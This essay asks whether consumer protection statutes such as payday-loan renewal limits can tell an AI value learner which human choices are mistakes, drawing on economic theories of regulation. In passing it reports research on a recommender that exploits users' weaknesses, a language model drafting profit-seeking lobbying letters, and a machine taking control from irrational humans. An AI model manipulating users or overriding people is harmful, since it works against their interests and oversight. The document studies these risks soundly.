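# Interest Groups and the Origins of Consumer Protection Law: Can a Value Learner Trust Statutes as Evidence of Mistakes?

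## Why a value learner might consult consumer law

Consumer protection law governs what businesses may sell to individuals, on what terms and with what information. It covers the purity of food, the truth of advertisements, the sale of shares, the licensing of trades and the terms of loans. Scholars disagree about where these rules come from. Some say legislatures pass them in response to harm done to buyers, while others say organized sellers and professions obtain them for their own profit. The dispute also bears on the computer science problem of how a machine could work out what people want, given that people often choose badly.

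A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their behaviour and other evidence. The best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from a record of their actions. Most versions assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random slips at most. But people also err in regular, predictable ways, and a learner that doesn't account for this will mistake their errors for preferences. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates the problem with a simulated video recommender. One version had information about its users' tastes and weaknesses and aimed only at completed viewings. Users finished 77 percent of its videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else. Another version picked the video each user would like best. Users finished only 46 percent of its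 videos but ended up better off. These figures come from formulas the researchers chose, not from data on real viewers, but they show how much people's behaviour can differ from what benefits them.

To keep the two apart, a learner has to know which choices were mistakes. Statutes that restrict what consumers can buy look like a public list of such mistakes.

### A loan renewed ten times

In the United States, a payday loan is a small loan that usually falls due on the borrower's next payday. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, put the typical price at $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of 391 percent. Suppose a woman borrows $300 on these terms. After two weeks she owes $345. She pays the $45 fee and renews the loan, does the same at the next nine due dates, and pays off the loan at the one after that. She has paid $495 in fees to borrow $300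 for twenty-two weeks.

Long sequences like hers are common. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2014), the federal regulator, found that borrowers renewed more than 80 percent of payday loans, or followed them with another, within 14 days. It also found that roughly half of all loans belonged to sequences of ten or more. Only 15 percent of new loans start a sequence that long, according to *CFPB Releases Report on Payday Lending*, the law firm Goodwin Procter's summary of the study.

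Perhaps she needed the cash that much. If a dollar on each due date is worth 25 percent more to her than a dollar two weeks later, repaying the loan costs her the equivalent of $431 in later money. Renewing it, by paying the fee now and the balance in two weeks, costs her $401, so renewal is the better choice each time.

Or she may be making a mistake. Economists describe present focus with a number β, below one, by which a person discounts everything in the future, however near. If her β is 0.8, the $345 she would owe in two weeks feels like $276. With the $45 fee, renewing seems to cost $321, while repaying today costs $345. So she renews, expecting to repay next time, but then she makes the same calculation and renews again. A month earlier, when both dates were still in the future, she would have chosen to pay $345 on the first date over a total of $390 by the second.

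The ten renewals fit both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the renewals fit a great many other accounts too. Their model divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what she values by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner, p, contains all her skill, haste and bias, and turns a reward function into a policy, π, a rule for what to do in each situation. An observer can see only the policy, and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

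Their first theorem is that any reward function can belong to such a pair, because for any R one can posit a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. Three of the absurd pairs that result matter most. Let R score 1 for whatever the borrower does and 0 for everything else. A rational planner with reward R renews ten times, because under R the borrower values renewing. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst available action, does the same with reward −R, under which she hates renewing. An indifferent planner, which renews ten times under any reward, fits a reward of zero everywhere, under which she wants nothing.

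Armstrong and Mindermann measure error by regret, the gap between how well a person's policy does and how well the best policy would do, judged by her own reward function. If she is rational with reward R, or indifferent with reward zero, her regret is zero and she has never made a mistake. If she is anti-rational, all her choices have been mistakes. The ordinary view, that she shops sensibly but handles this loan badly, matches none of these three descriptions.

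Longer observation would not help, since the theorem already assumes that the learner knows her policy perfectly. The economists Heidhues and Strack (2021) reached a narrower result of the same kind in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, which studies people who put off a task until a deadline. Someone may delay out of present focus, or because the task is harder on some days than others and tomorrow may be easier. In their example of a parking fine due within thirty days, they gave one person no present focus and another a β of 0.8, with somewhat different costs of paying. On every day, the two people's chances of paying differed by less than 0.5 percent. A payday borrower may likewise be waiting for a good week's income, as Allcott and colleagues point out, and the dates of her renewals cannot rule this out.

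### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

When too many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. A learner could formalize this preference by ranking planner-reward pairs according to the length of the shortest computer program that generates each one. One might hope that the absurd pairs would require long, contrived programs.

Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can turn the policy into each of the three absurd pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward in the true pair gives another pair that fits and is almost as short, so a simplicity rule cannot distinguish what the borrower wants from its exact opposite.

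The true pair is also probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of her choices present focus distorts, by how much, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give arguments for it. They prove the result about the absurd pairs, provided the programming language is reasonable, meaning that operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also tried measures that count running time and got much the same results.

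The learner lacks a normative assumption, a premise about values or rationality that it cannot get from behaviour alone and that someone must supply. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share premises of this sort. But Gorman and Armstrong think a full hand-made list of them would be prohibitively complex, and they compare normative assumptions to the labelled examples from which a machine-learning system generalizes.

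That comparison suggests looking for labels that already exist. A mistake label is evidence that a type of choice goes against the chooser's own interests. It might come from a psychologist's experiment, the regrets of people who made the choice, or a statute. Proposals to align AI systems with law in general would draw on far more of the legal code, but consumer law is where legislators most often appear to judge what a buyer does with her own money.

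### What a limit on renewals may mean

A consumer protection statute restricts what sellers may offer people buying for their own use, or dictates what sellers must tell them. Its stated purpose is to protect those buyers. Missouri's payday loan statute, as published by the state's Division of Finance, bars lenders from renewing a loan more than six times and requires borrowers to pay off at least 5 percent of the original sum at each renewal. Under that law, the woman with the $300 loan would have had to stop four renewals sooner, and would have cut her debt by at least $15 at each renewal.

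A learner that took this as a label marking the seventh renewal as a mistake could rule out two of the absurd readings, the rational and the indifferent, because neither allows for any mistakes. It could not rule out the anti-rational reading, on which everything she does is a mistake. To exclude that reading, the learner also needs some choices it can treat as sound, and the obvious candidates are those that no legislature has restricted. It therefore has to draw conclusions from the absence of a law as well as from its presence.

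Even the presence of a law is hard to interpret, because legislators may restrict a sale for any of four reasons. They may believe that people choose badly even when they know the terms, that sellers hide facts, that sellers have enough market power to overcharge, or that the sale harms somebody other than the buyer.

Of the beliefs that might motivate a consumer law, only the belief that people choose badly is directly a judgment about their choices. If a lender has concealed a fee, the borrower may have reasoned well from what she knew, and the remedy is to tell her about it. Her uninformed choice is poor evidence of what she values, but her next choice, made knowing the fee, may be good evidence. If a lender overcharges, renewing the loan may still be her best option, and a learner that marked the renewal as an error would mistake the lender's market position for a fault in her choice.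 If her renewals leave a landlord or a brother waiting for money, they harm someone else but may serve her exactly as she intends.

A single statute can rest on several of these grounds. Besides the limit on renewals, the Missouri Division of Finance's *Payday Lenders* lists a 75 percent cap on interest and fees, a duty to post rates conspicuously, and a right to cancel free of charge by the end of the lender's next business day. The posting rule is aimed at hidden facts. The price cap could be a response to market power or to a belief that people agree to prices they should refuse. Free cancellation makes the most sense if borrowers act in haste. A learner would have to identify the grounds for each provision separately, and often could not do so from the wording alone.

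Evidence about the market can narrow the possibilities. In Indiana, where Allcott and colleagues ran their study, the large lenders displayed their charges in dollars and as annual rates, both in shops and online. Opening a shop took little capital, and a 2009 estimate put the industry's pre-tax margins below 9 percent. The economists concluded that neither hidden fees nor market power was likely to matter much there. If so, a limit on renewals is best defended as a judgment about borrowers' choices, and one can ask whether that judgment is correct.

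### Two ways for the label to be wrong

Consumer law can mislead a value learner by restricting a choice that isn't a mistake (a false positive) or by leaving a mistaken choice unrestricted (a false negative). Payday lending plausibly offers an example of each, because Allcott and colleagues gathered evidence about borrowers that is independent of any legislature.

The researchers surveyed customers at 41 shops and compared the answers of 1,205 of them with later borrowing records. On average, the borrowers put their chance of taking another payday loan within eight weeks at 70 percent. Among those not offered a reward for staying out of payday debt, 74 percent took one. The least experienced quarter underestimated the chance by 20 percentage points, while the rest were right on average. The researchers also asked borrowers what guaranteed sum they would value as much as a $100 reward for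 staying out of payday debt for those eight weeks. Borrowers valued the reward 30 percent more than they would have if they were indifferent to risk and content with their own future choices, so in effect they were willing to pay for help in borrowing less.

Most of these people foresaw their repeat borrowing and still wished to do less of it. In the economists' model of borrower welfare, which incorporates these findings, banning payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat borrowing helps under some assumptions. Eighteen states had effectively banned the loans by 2019. If the model is right, a learner that treated those bans as labels marking a first payday loan as a mistake would have had eighteen false positives. But the model counts a borrower's long-run preferences as her real ones, a normative assumption that the economists themselves call somewhat controversial.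 It also describes a market that already had loan caps and disclosure rules.

The false negatives occur in states whose limits have little effect. The State of Indiana's *Indiana Small Loan Law* (2025) describes rules that forbade renewal but let a borrower repay a loan and take out a new one. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, she had to wait seven days before borrowing again after the initial loan and five consecutive ones. That is less than one pay cycle, and Allcott and colleagues judged that the pause had limited impact. A learner that treated her later loans as sound because the law permitted them would ignore the borrowers who wanted their borrowing restricted.

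One statute can also allow some mistakes and forbid some sensible choices. A legislature sets one limit on renewals for everybody, but newcomers made the error in foresight that the survey found. A third renewal, which the law allows, may already be a mistake for a novice, while a seventh, which it forbids, may be a sensible choice for an experienced borrower with an urgent bill.

After a false negative, the system concludes that the person wants to renew and makes renewing easier, whereas a false positive gives it grounds to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that served people's preferences perfectly would take control away from an irrational human. A false positive would lead it to do this to someone who was not irrational in that respect.

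How often each error occurs depends on how the labels are produced. A politically produced label is a mistake label taken from a statute, whose passage depended on lobbying and votes as well as on the facts. Missouri's limit is odd for a finding about borrowers. The clause that forbids a seventh renewal also requires the lender to grant the first six if the borrower asks in writing and pays what is due, though nothing known about borrowers' judgment changes between the sixth request and the seventh. The terms around the limit have also changed. A 2002 bill in the Missouri Senate replaced a 10 percent cut in principal starting at the fifth renewal with a cut of at least 5 percent starting at the first. A 2019 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would have lowered the limit from six to two and let lenders refuse to renew at all.

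A legislature trying to help borrowers has to set a limit somewhere, and may revise it as it learns more. A settlement between lenders and their critics would also produce a round number and periodic attempts to change it. Scholars of public choice, who study politics on the assumption that legislators and lobbies pursue their own aims, would expect such a settlement. The learner consulted the statute because the borrower's conduct could not reveal whether she was choosing well, but legislators' votes are also conduct and raise a similar problem. Before the learner can use the limit of six as evidence about the borrower, it has to determine whether the people who set that limit were judging her choices or bargaining over them.

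## The view that statutes record public judgment

Public-interest theory holds that regulation answers market failures or consumer errors. If the theory is right about Missouri, the legislators who settled on six renewals were judging the loan market and its customers, if only roughly. The best case for the theory identifies an economic problem that buyers cannot solve alone and a reason for legislators to solve it for them. Some writers on AI go further and propose that machines learn human values from the resulting laws.

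### How a standard can bring good sellers back

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to honey. Suppose 100 producers each have one jar of pure honey to sell, 100 have one jar of honey blended with syrup, and 100 have one jar of coloured syrup. All the jars look alike.

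| | Worth to a buyer | Cost to the producer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure honey | $12 | $9 |
| Blend | $9 | $6.50 |
| Syrup | $3 | $1 |

Every jar is worth more to a buyer than it costs to produce, so all 300 would sell if buyers could tell them apart. Since they can't, they will pay no more than the average jar is worth, which is $8. The producers of pure honey need at least $9, so they leave the market. The average remaining jar is worth $6, which doesn't cover the cost of the blend, so the blenders leave too. Only syrup is left, selling for between $1 and $3.

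Now suppose a law bans the syrup. The average jar of the other two kinds is worth $10.50 to buyers, so any price between $9 and $10.50 suits both them and the producers, who return to the market. The total gain from trade (what the jars are worth to buyers minus what they cost to produce) rises from $200 to $550. Honest labels would raise the gain to $750, but only if buyers could check them.

Hayne Leland's "Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing" (1979) found that a minimum standard of this kind is more likely to help where buyers care a great deal about quality and will keep buying at a higher price, where better quality costs little extra to supply, and where poor quality is worth little to anyone. It also found that a profession allowed to set its own standard would be more likely to set it too high than too low. The honey producers would be tempted to set theirs too high. Under the ban on syrup,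 a producer of pure honey earns at most $1.50 a jar. If the law also banned the blend, she could earn up to $3, although the total gain from trade would fall to $300.

A value learner that saw people buying syrup and nobody buying honey before the ban might conclude that people don't care for honey. A law passed to solve the problem would be evidence against that conclusion. But the buyers had made no mistake, because it was sensible to refuse to pay $9 for a jar that might well contain syrup. Public-interest theory can therefore correctly explain why a statute was passed even when the statute is no use as a mistake label.

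### From public opinion to statute

Legislators might not pass a law even if it would help buyers. People usually expect them to pass it because they face elections. The legal scholar Richard McAdams built a theory on this in "An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law" (2000), which explains how a law can change people's behaviour even without the threat of punishment.

Suppose a man who smokes at bus stops would rather not annoy people, but doesn't know how many mind. His city council members have a better idea, because they read polls, answer letters and meet voters, and they may lose their seats if they misjudge public opinion. They are therefore more likely to ban smoking at bus stops if most people dislike it than if most people don't care. When the man hears of a ban, he can infer that more people mind than he had thought, and he may stop smoking there even if no one enforces the ban.

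In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) would have an AI system read statutes to learn what citizens think, much as the smoker reads the ban. He considers polls only the second-best source, since pollsters ask about prominent issues, rarely cover local ones, and get answers that depend heavily on the wording of the questions. He argues that legislators have already taken the polls into account, and quotes McAdams's description of legislation as "a handy aggregation of the polling data on which the legislators relied". He also prefers law to a fixed ethical theory, because legislatures have a procedure for revising the law as opinion changes.

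Legislators may pool knowledge as well as opinion. Dhammika Dharmapala and McAdams argued this in 2003 using the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each of 101 legislators has a 55 percent chance of judging correctly whether a product harms its buyers, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same briefing, the majority will be right only as often as the briefing is.

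Even if a statute shows what citizens think of a practice, it may not show whether the practice is a mistake. Nay gives examples of different things a law can express. A ban on discrimination in hiring conveys what people condemn, a ban on using a phone while driving conveys what they think is dangerous, and a rule about which side of the road to drive on merely coordinates them. Only the phone ban resembles a mistake label, and even there the driver endangers others as well as himself. Voters who support a ban on payday loans, most of whom have never taken one out, may believe that borrowers choose badly or may simply dislike moneylenders.

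The electoral argument is also weaker for laws that voters don't notice. A legislator who supports an unpopular tax may lose her seat, but few voters will know how she voted on the minimum repayment at each renewal of a payday loan. Pollsters are unlikely to have asked about that rule either. Nay values statutes partly because they cover matters that polls leave out, but on those matters legislators know least about public opinion and have least reason to fear it.

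### Lobbies and what legislators hear

Nay concedes that special interest groups can influence legislation and that law partly reflects who has held power, but he holds that statutes largely match citizens' beliefs. He bases this on the argument about legislators' incentives, not on a comparison of statutes with public opinion. He leaves open how a machine should weight laws by their expressive power, meaning how much each one conveys about citizens' views. He suggests that newer laws may be more current, and that the weights should take account of whether a law expresses the views of historically marginalized groups. A learner would need separate weights to account for lobbying.

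*A Case for AI Safety via Law* (Johnston, 2023) puts more trust in legislation. Johnston objects to having machines learn values by watching people, because people act inconsistently and irrationally. He argues that machines should instead "do as we say, not as we do", and by what we say he means the laws we enact through an effective democratic process.

Payday lending shows why this view is appealing. Voters would decide on a renewal limit in advance, away from the pressure of the due date. If borrowers like those in the Indiana survey, who wanted help borrowing less, had voted for limits on themselves, the resulting statute would be excellent evidence of their mistakes.

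Whether a statute is evidence of this kind depends on whose wishes the legislature followed. Johnston asserts that a minority, however powerful, cannot manipulate laws for selfish ends, but he also accepts that critics are right to fault legal systems for being corrupt and open to manipulation. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if the first describes an ideal. He says that democratic law should reflect agreement among a significant majority of those affected, and a minority would find it hard to exploit a law that met this condition. But a learner cannot tell from the Missouri code which of its provisions met it.

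Because lobbyists argue in terms of the public good, it is harder to tell whether a statute records public judgment. For *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had an OpenAI language model draft letters from companies to members of Congress. The model's first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, supported a bill requiring Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices. Nay then told the model to propose changes that would increase the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them. The second letter asked that negotiators consider the cost of research and marketing, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable".

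Nay worries that AI systems may influence legislation in ways that no longer extend human intentions, making statutes a poor guide to human values. Human lobbyists can also have this effect by disguising a client's interest. If 101 legislators base their view of a product on similar letters, they are no longer judging independently, and the majority may be no better informed than the person who wrote the letters.

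### Obeying a law and learning from it

A machine can obey a statute by refusing to do what it forbids, or it can infer from the statute what people value. Writers on AI and law often conflate these two uses. Johnston wants machines to know the law and abide by it, but he also treats democratic law and consensus ethics as essentially equivalent, which would make obeying the law much the same as respecting people's values. Nay is more interested in inference. He writes that law, if properly parsed, offers "the most legitimate computational comprehension of societal values available". He seems to treat a source's legitimacy as evidence of how well it describes people.

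The two uses differ in the case of the woman with the $300 loan. Suppose she asks an AI assistant at her Missouri lender for a seventh renewal. An assistant that obeys the law will refuse, whether or not the renewal would harm her. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI systems around law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain why refusing might be right. In a democracy, at least in principle, legislatures make law in public and answer to voters for it, whereas companies write the rules for their AI systems with little public input. That is a reason to obey even a limit that the legislature chose badly.

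If she then moves to a state that allows more renewals, a lender's assistant there may grant her one, even though her income, needs and weaknesses haven't changed. A learner that took both states' laws as accurate would have to conclude that the same renewal was a mistake in one state and sound in the other. A machine that learns from these laws has to work out which legislature was right, if either was, whereas a machine that obeys them only needs to know which state's law applies, a problem that Kolt and colleagues discuss.

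Similarly, if Missouri repealed its limit on loan renewals tomorrow, lenders would no longer have to observe it, but any good reasons for thinking a seventh renewal harmful would remain, unless legislators had acted on new evidence about borrowers.

Learning from a bad law can also do harm beyond the law's scope. An assistant that obeys a badly chosen limit on payday loan renewals will refuse some sensible renewals. A learner that takes the limit as a sign that people borrow too readily may also steer them away from credit cards or loans from relatives, which the legislature never considered. Legitimacy is therefore enough to justify obeying many laws, but learning from a law also requires that the legislature was right about people's mistakes.

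Kolt and colleagues mainly make claims about obedience. They call legal alignment necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, because law encodes only a small part of a community's values. This is another reason for a value learner not to take the absence of a law as approval. Kolt and colleagues also observe that legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement. A legislature may set a speed limit knowing that drivers will sometimes exceed it, so the limit may not be the speed that legislators think best.

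They think an AI system clearly should not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide, but they find it harder to say what it should do about laws that reflect or amplify existing disparities of power. Their examples include a tax law that harms most of the population but that nobody challenges, and one that harms a minority with too little influence to change it. Allowing machines to choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, so they suggest international human rights as one possible standard.

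Their survey uses regulatory capture, in which the firms subject to a law come to control it, mainly as an analogy. They fear that AI systems that take part in lawmaking could end up writing the rules that govern AI. How often ordinary consumer statutes began this way is a separate question, and it matters more for learning from a law than for obeying it. A barber has to obey a licensing law no matter who lobbied for it. But if established barbers obtained the law to keep out competitors, it may be weak evidence that their customers were choosing badly.

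### Which laws to expect

If public-interest theory is right, we should find consumer laws where buyers are being hurt, in markets where people cannot judge quality before they buy or often misunderstand the terms. Legislators should mostly leave alone goods that people can safely judge by trying them. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can also reassure buyers, so laws should be rarer where these work well. New laws should follow evidence of harm, and legislators should relax them when buyers gain other ways to protect themselves.

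A standard meant to protect buyers should apply to established sellers as well as newcomers, because syrup from an old firm is no better than syrup from a new one. It should exclude the syrup but not the blend. After it takes effect, quality should rise, or losses fall, by enough to justify any increase in price. If McAdams is right about elections, these predictions should hold best for laws that many voters noticed.

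Evidence that sellers campaigned for a statute does not show that it failed to serve buyers. A ban on syrup can benefit both buyers and the producers of pure honey, who could not sell any honey without it. Those producers have good reason to lobby for the ban and even to help draft it. Stronger evidence against the theory would be a law that restricts more than buyers' protection requires and profits the sellers who campaigned for it, as a ban on the blend would.

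## The view that regulation serves organized producers

Private-interest theory holds that organized groups obtain regulation because they profit from it. A law that banned the honey blend along with the syrup would fit this theory, because honey producers care far more about honey law than consumers do.

### Two dollars against eight thousand

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained why some groups act on their shared interests and others don't. Suppose a state is considering a rule that would make it harder to become a locksmith. The rule would raise prices, which would cost ten million consumers $2 a year each and earn the 2,000 existing locksmiths an extra $8,000 a year each.

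Consumers would lose $20 million a year and locksmiths would gain $16 million, so the state as a whole would be $4 million worse off. The $16 million is a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. The other $4 million is a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody else's gain. It comes from jobs that customers would have paid for at the old price but would do without at the new one.

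If each side could bargain as a bloc, the consumers would win, because stopping the rule is worth more to them than passing it is worth to the locksmiths. But a consumer has little reason to spend an evening reading a bill to save $2, and most consumers would never hear of it. They have a diffuse interest, which is one shared by many people who each have too little at stake to organize. A locksmith with $8,000 a year at stake will read the bill and may travel to the state capital to testify.

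Each locksmith is also tempted to be a free rider, someone who enjoys a benefit and leaves others to pay for it. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million, or $500 per locksmith. If one locksmith's $500, a two-thousandth of the total, raises the chance of success by about that much, it is worth roughly $4 a year to her. If the others succeed without her, she gets the $8,000 anyway.

Olson argued that small groups overcome this temptation more easily. If four companies did all the state's locksmithing, each would gain $4 million a year, and any of them could fund the whole campaign and still profit. A larger group needs some other way to collect the money. A trade association might sell insurance or training to its members and pay for lobbying with the proceeds. The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, credited this idea to Thomas Moore and Olson and noted that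 nobody had tested it. Ten million consumers could match the locksmiths' $1 million by giving ten cents each, but collecting the money would cost more than it raised.

### What industries want and what parties need

Stigler used this logic to explain who gets which laws. His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a product that political parties supply. Industries want it because governments can lawfully force people to do things and companies can't.

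An industry may seek four kinds of favour. The most obvious is a cash subsidy, but cash attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it. Stigler explained the limits on American oil imports this way, which added $5 billion or more a year to the cost of petroleum products. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if existing refiners had not had to share it with every new refinery.

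Industries with enough influence therefore try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the government to hold back substitutes for its product and promote goods people buy with it. In Stigler's example, butter producers want less margarine and more bread. Finally, an industry may want the government to fix prices, because existing firms can still compete when newcomers can't enter. A trucking company, for example, can add trucks and undercut its rivals.

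All of these favours except the subsidy can take the form of consumer protection. An examination for locksmiths controls entry, a purity standard can exclude a substitute, and a ban on misleading discounts can keep prices up. A value learner that treated such laws as labels for mistakes might conclude that people err when they hire a cheap locksmith, buy margarine or look for a bargain.

To explain why parties grant these favours, Stigler compared voting with shopping. A traveller chooses between train and plane whenever she makes a trip, and people who don't travel have no say. Elections happen every few years, include everybody, and settle hundreds of questions at once, so voters learn little about most of them. Parties need votes and resources, and an industry can offer both by donating, raising funds, finding jobs for party workers and rallying its members.

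Stigler thought that a legislator who felt sure of re-election would vote against policies that harmed society. But if she refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to replace her. She can't make up for their lost support with the combined support of everyone who mildly dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary naval shipyards.

Still, industries don't get everything they ask for. Small firms have votes, so they receive larger quotas than efficiency would justify. Official reviews take time and money, and one study that Stigler cited found that they raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent. Other organized groups may also resist. Stigler expected an occupation that works for a single industry with few employers to have difficulty obtaining a licensing law. A large occupation that serves everyone, he thought, would meet no organized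 opposition. If he was right, sellers are likely to get their way in consumer law, because the buyers are individuals.

His most striking evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s, railways were losing short-distance freight to them, and every state limited their size and weight. The public had its own reason to want limits, since heavy trucks damage roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Road damage doesn't explain this difference, because a given load does the same damage however many stations the truck serves.

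Stigler also compared weight limits across the states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were better. One would expect the last result if legislators cared about the roads.

### Why a politician stops short of monopoly

In "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student, worked out how far a politician would go to please an industry, which Stigler had not done.

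Peltzman's politician chooses a price, p, to win as much support as possible. Her support is a function M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit above a normal return. Support falls as the price rises, because buyers dislike paying more, and rises with profit, because sellers reward her for it. Profit is zero at the competitive price and grows with the price until it peaks at the monopoly price, beyond which lost sales outweigh the higher charge.

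A small rise in price therefore costs her some support among buyers and brings her some from sellers. She stops raising it when the two effects cancel out:

M<sub>p</sub> + M<sub>π</sub> · π′(p) = 0, or π′(p) = −M<sub>p</sub> / M<sub>π</sub>

Here M<sub>p</sub> is the rate at which support changes with price if profit stays the same, M<sub>π</sub> is the rate at which it changes with profit, and π′(p) is the rate at which profit changes with price. Since M<sub>p</sub> is negative and M<sub>π</sub> is positive, π′(p) must be positive. Profit would still rise if she raised the price slightly, so the price she chooses must be below the monopoly level.

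For the price to end up above the competitive level as well, the first small increase must win more support from sellers than it loses among buyers. This is likely if buyers barely notice a small increase but grow angrier with each further one.

Suppose a city sets the fee for opening a locked door. Each job costs a locksmith $20, including a normal wage, and the number of jobs a year, in thousands, is 100 minus the fee in dollars. The competitive fee is then $20 and the monopoly fee is $60. Suppose the politician gains one point of support for every $1,000 of locksmiths' profit and loses points equal to the square of the number of dollars by which the fee exceeds $20.

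| Fee | Annual profit | Points from locksmiths | Points lost among buyers | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | $700,000 | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| $40 | $1,200,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
| $50 | $1,500,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| $60 | $1,600,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

She does best with a $40 fee. Raising it to $60 would gain her 400 points from the locksmiths but lose her 1,200 from buyers.

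If the locksmiths controlled her completely, they would have her set the fee at $60. In Peltzman's model, she sets it lower as long as buyers have any political weight, because close to the monopoly price a further increase adds almost nothing to profit but still loses votes. Pure capture is therefore the extreme case in which raising the price loses no votes.

How her decision affects buyers depends on what they paid before. In a city where competing locksmiths charged $20, a fee of $40 doubles the price. In a city where a single firm charged $60, the same fee cuts the price by a third. Her motive is the same in both cities, so proof that a legislator cared only about support would not tell a value learner whether her law was good for buyers.

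### When the losers push back

Gary Becker shifted attention from politicians to the groups that pressure them. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models a contest between people who seek a subsidy and people who pay for it. Each group spends time and money on political pressure, and the result depends on what both groups do. A group with many free riders can still win if its opponents have even more.

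Competition between groups should favour rules with less deadweight loss. If two rules would each give the locksmiths $16 million, but one would cost consumers $20 million, as before, and the other $40 million, consumers would have twice as much reason to fight the second, more wasteful rule.

A law that corrects a market failure has a further advantage, because its beneficiaries gain more than the others lose and so can press harder for it than their opponents can press against it. Becker concluded that the same competition for political favours produces both laws that correct market failures and laws that reward the powerful.

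His argument is less reassuring for ordinary shoppers. Under the wasteful rule each consumer loses $4 a year instead of $2, which is still too little to make her read the bill. Waste restrains a lobby only if the people who bear the cost can exert some pressure.

The contest also uses up resources, as Gordon Tullock argued in 1967. If the locksmiths spent $5 million a year on lawyers and lobbyists to defend their rule, and those people could have done something useful instead, society's loss would rise from $4 million to $9 million.

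Lobbies may even prefer wasteful methods. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, considered groups whose influence depends on their size and who can't rely on politicians to keep promises about future policy. Such a group needs to keep its members. If a government paid every farmer a lump sum, some would take the money and leave farming, and the farm lobby would shrink. High crop prices reward only those who stay. Efficient favours may therefore be harder to defend at the next election, which gives a lobby a reason to resist the efficient methods that Becker's model predicts.

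### How often industries get their way

Stigler's article helped make "regulatory capture" a standard phrase, although he didn't use it there. Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had already described captured agencies in the 1950s. Stigler went further by arguing that industries often obtain the regulation in the first place.

Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's wording exaggerates the power of business, since companies often campaign against costly rules and lose. Coglianese makes the point more sharply in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, where he writes that the words "as a rule" make Stigler sound as if he is asserting an iron law. But Carrigan and Coglianese also call it "somewhat unfair" to hold Stigler to those words, because he denied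 in the same article that every large industry gets what it wants.

In the same collection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's claim false and lists regulations that don't fit it. In 2014, for example, the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, over strenuous opposition from carmakers. Sunstein's list refutes any claim that industries always win, but it can't show what usually happens, because he chose the examples himself and helped make these regulations.

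Carrigan and Coglianese also argue that Stigler failed to rule out the public-interest explanation of his evidence. Drawing on work by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, they point out that thinly populated states might have both longer railway journeys and less danger from heavy trucks. Legislators who cared only about safety could then have set the same limits. A similar reply applies to Stigler's finding that larger and more urban occupations tended to get licensing laws earlier, because customers may have most needed protection in those occupations. Population density would not explain why Texas and Louisiana counted railway stations, but that rule is a single case.

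In 1975 Stigler recommended inferring what a law was meant to do from what it actually did. Carpenter replies that a law can favour established companies even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a drug inspector starts out considering every possible failure rate equally likely for each of two manufacturers. The older firm has made 200 batches and the newer one has made two, all of them sound. By Laplace's rule of succession, she should put the chance that the next batch is bad at 1 in 202 for the older firm and 1 in 4 for the newer one. She will reasonably trust the older firm more, though neither has lobbied her.

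Carpenter and his colleagues found that a model of this sort fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration better than Stigler's theory does. So when a law benefits incumbents, that is weaker evidence that they influenced it than Stigler supposed.

Peltzman himself came to doubt that the theory explains how regulation begins. In an essay written fifty years after Stigler's article and quoted at length on the blog Conversable Economist, he discusses the rules on pollution, worker safety, pensions and dangerous consumer products that were spreading when the article appeared. Most of these rules applied to many industries at once, and the industries invariably resisted them. Peltzman thinks the theory better explains what happens after a law passes, when companies learn to deal with the new agency and gain a large say in its work.

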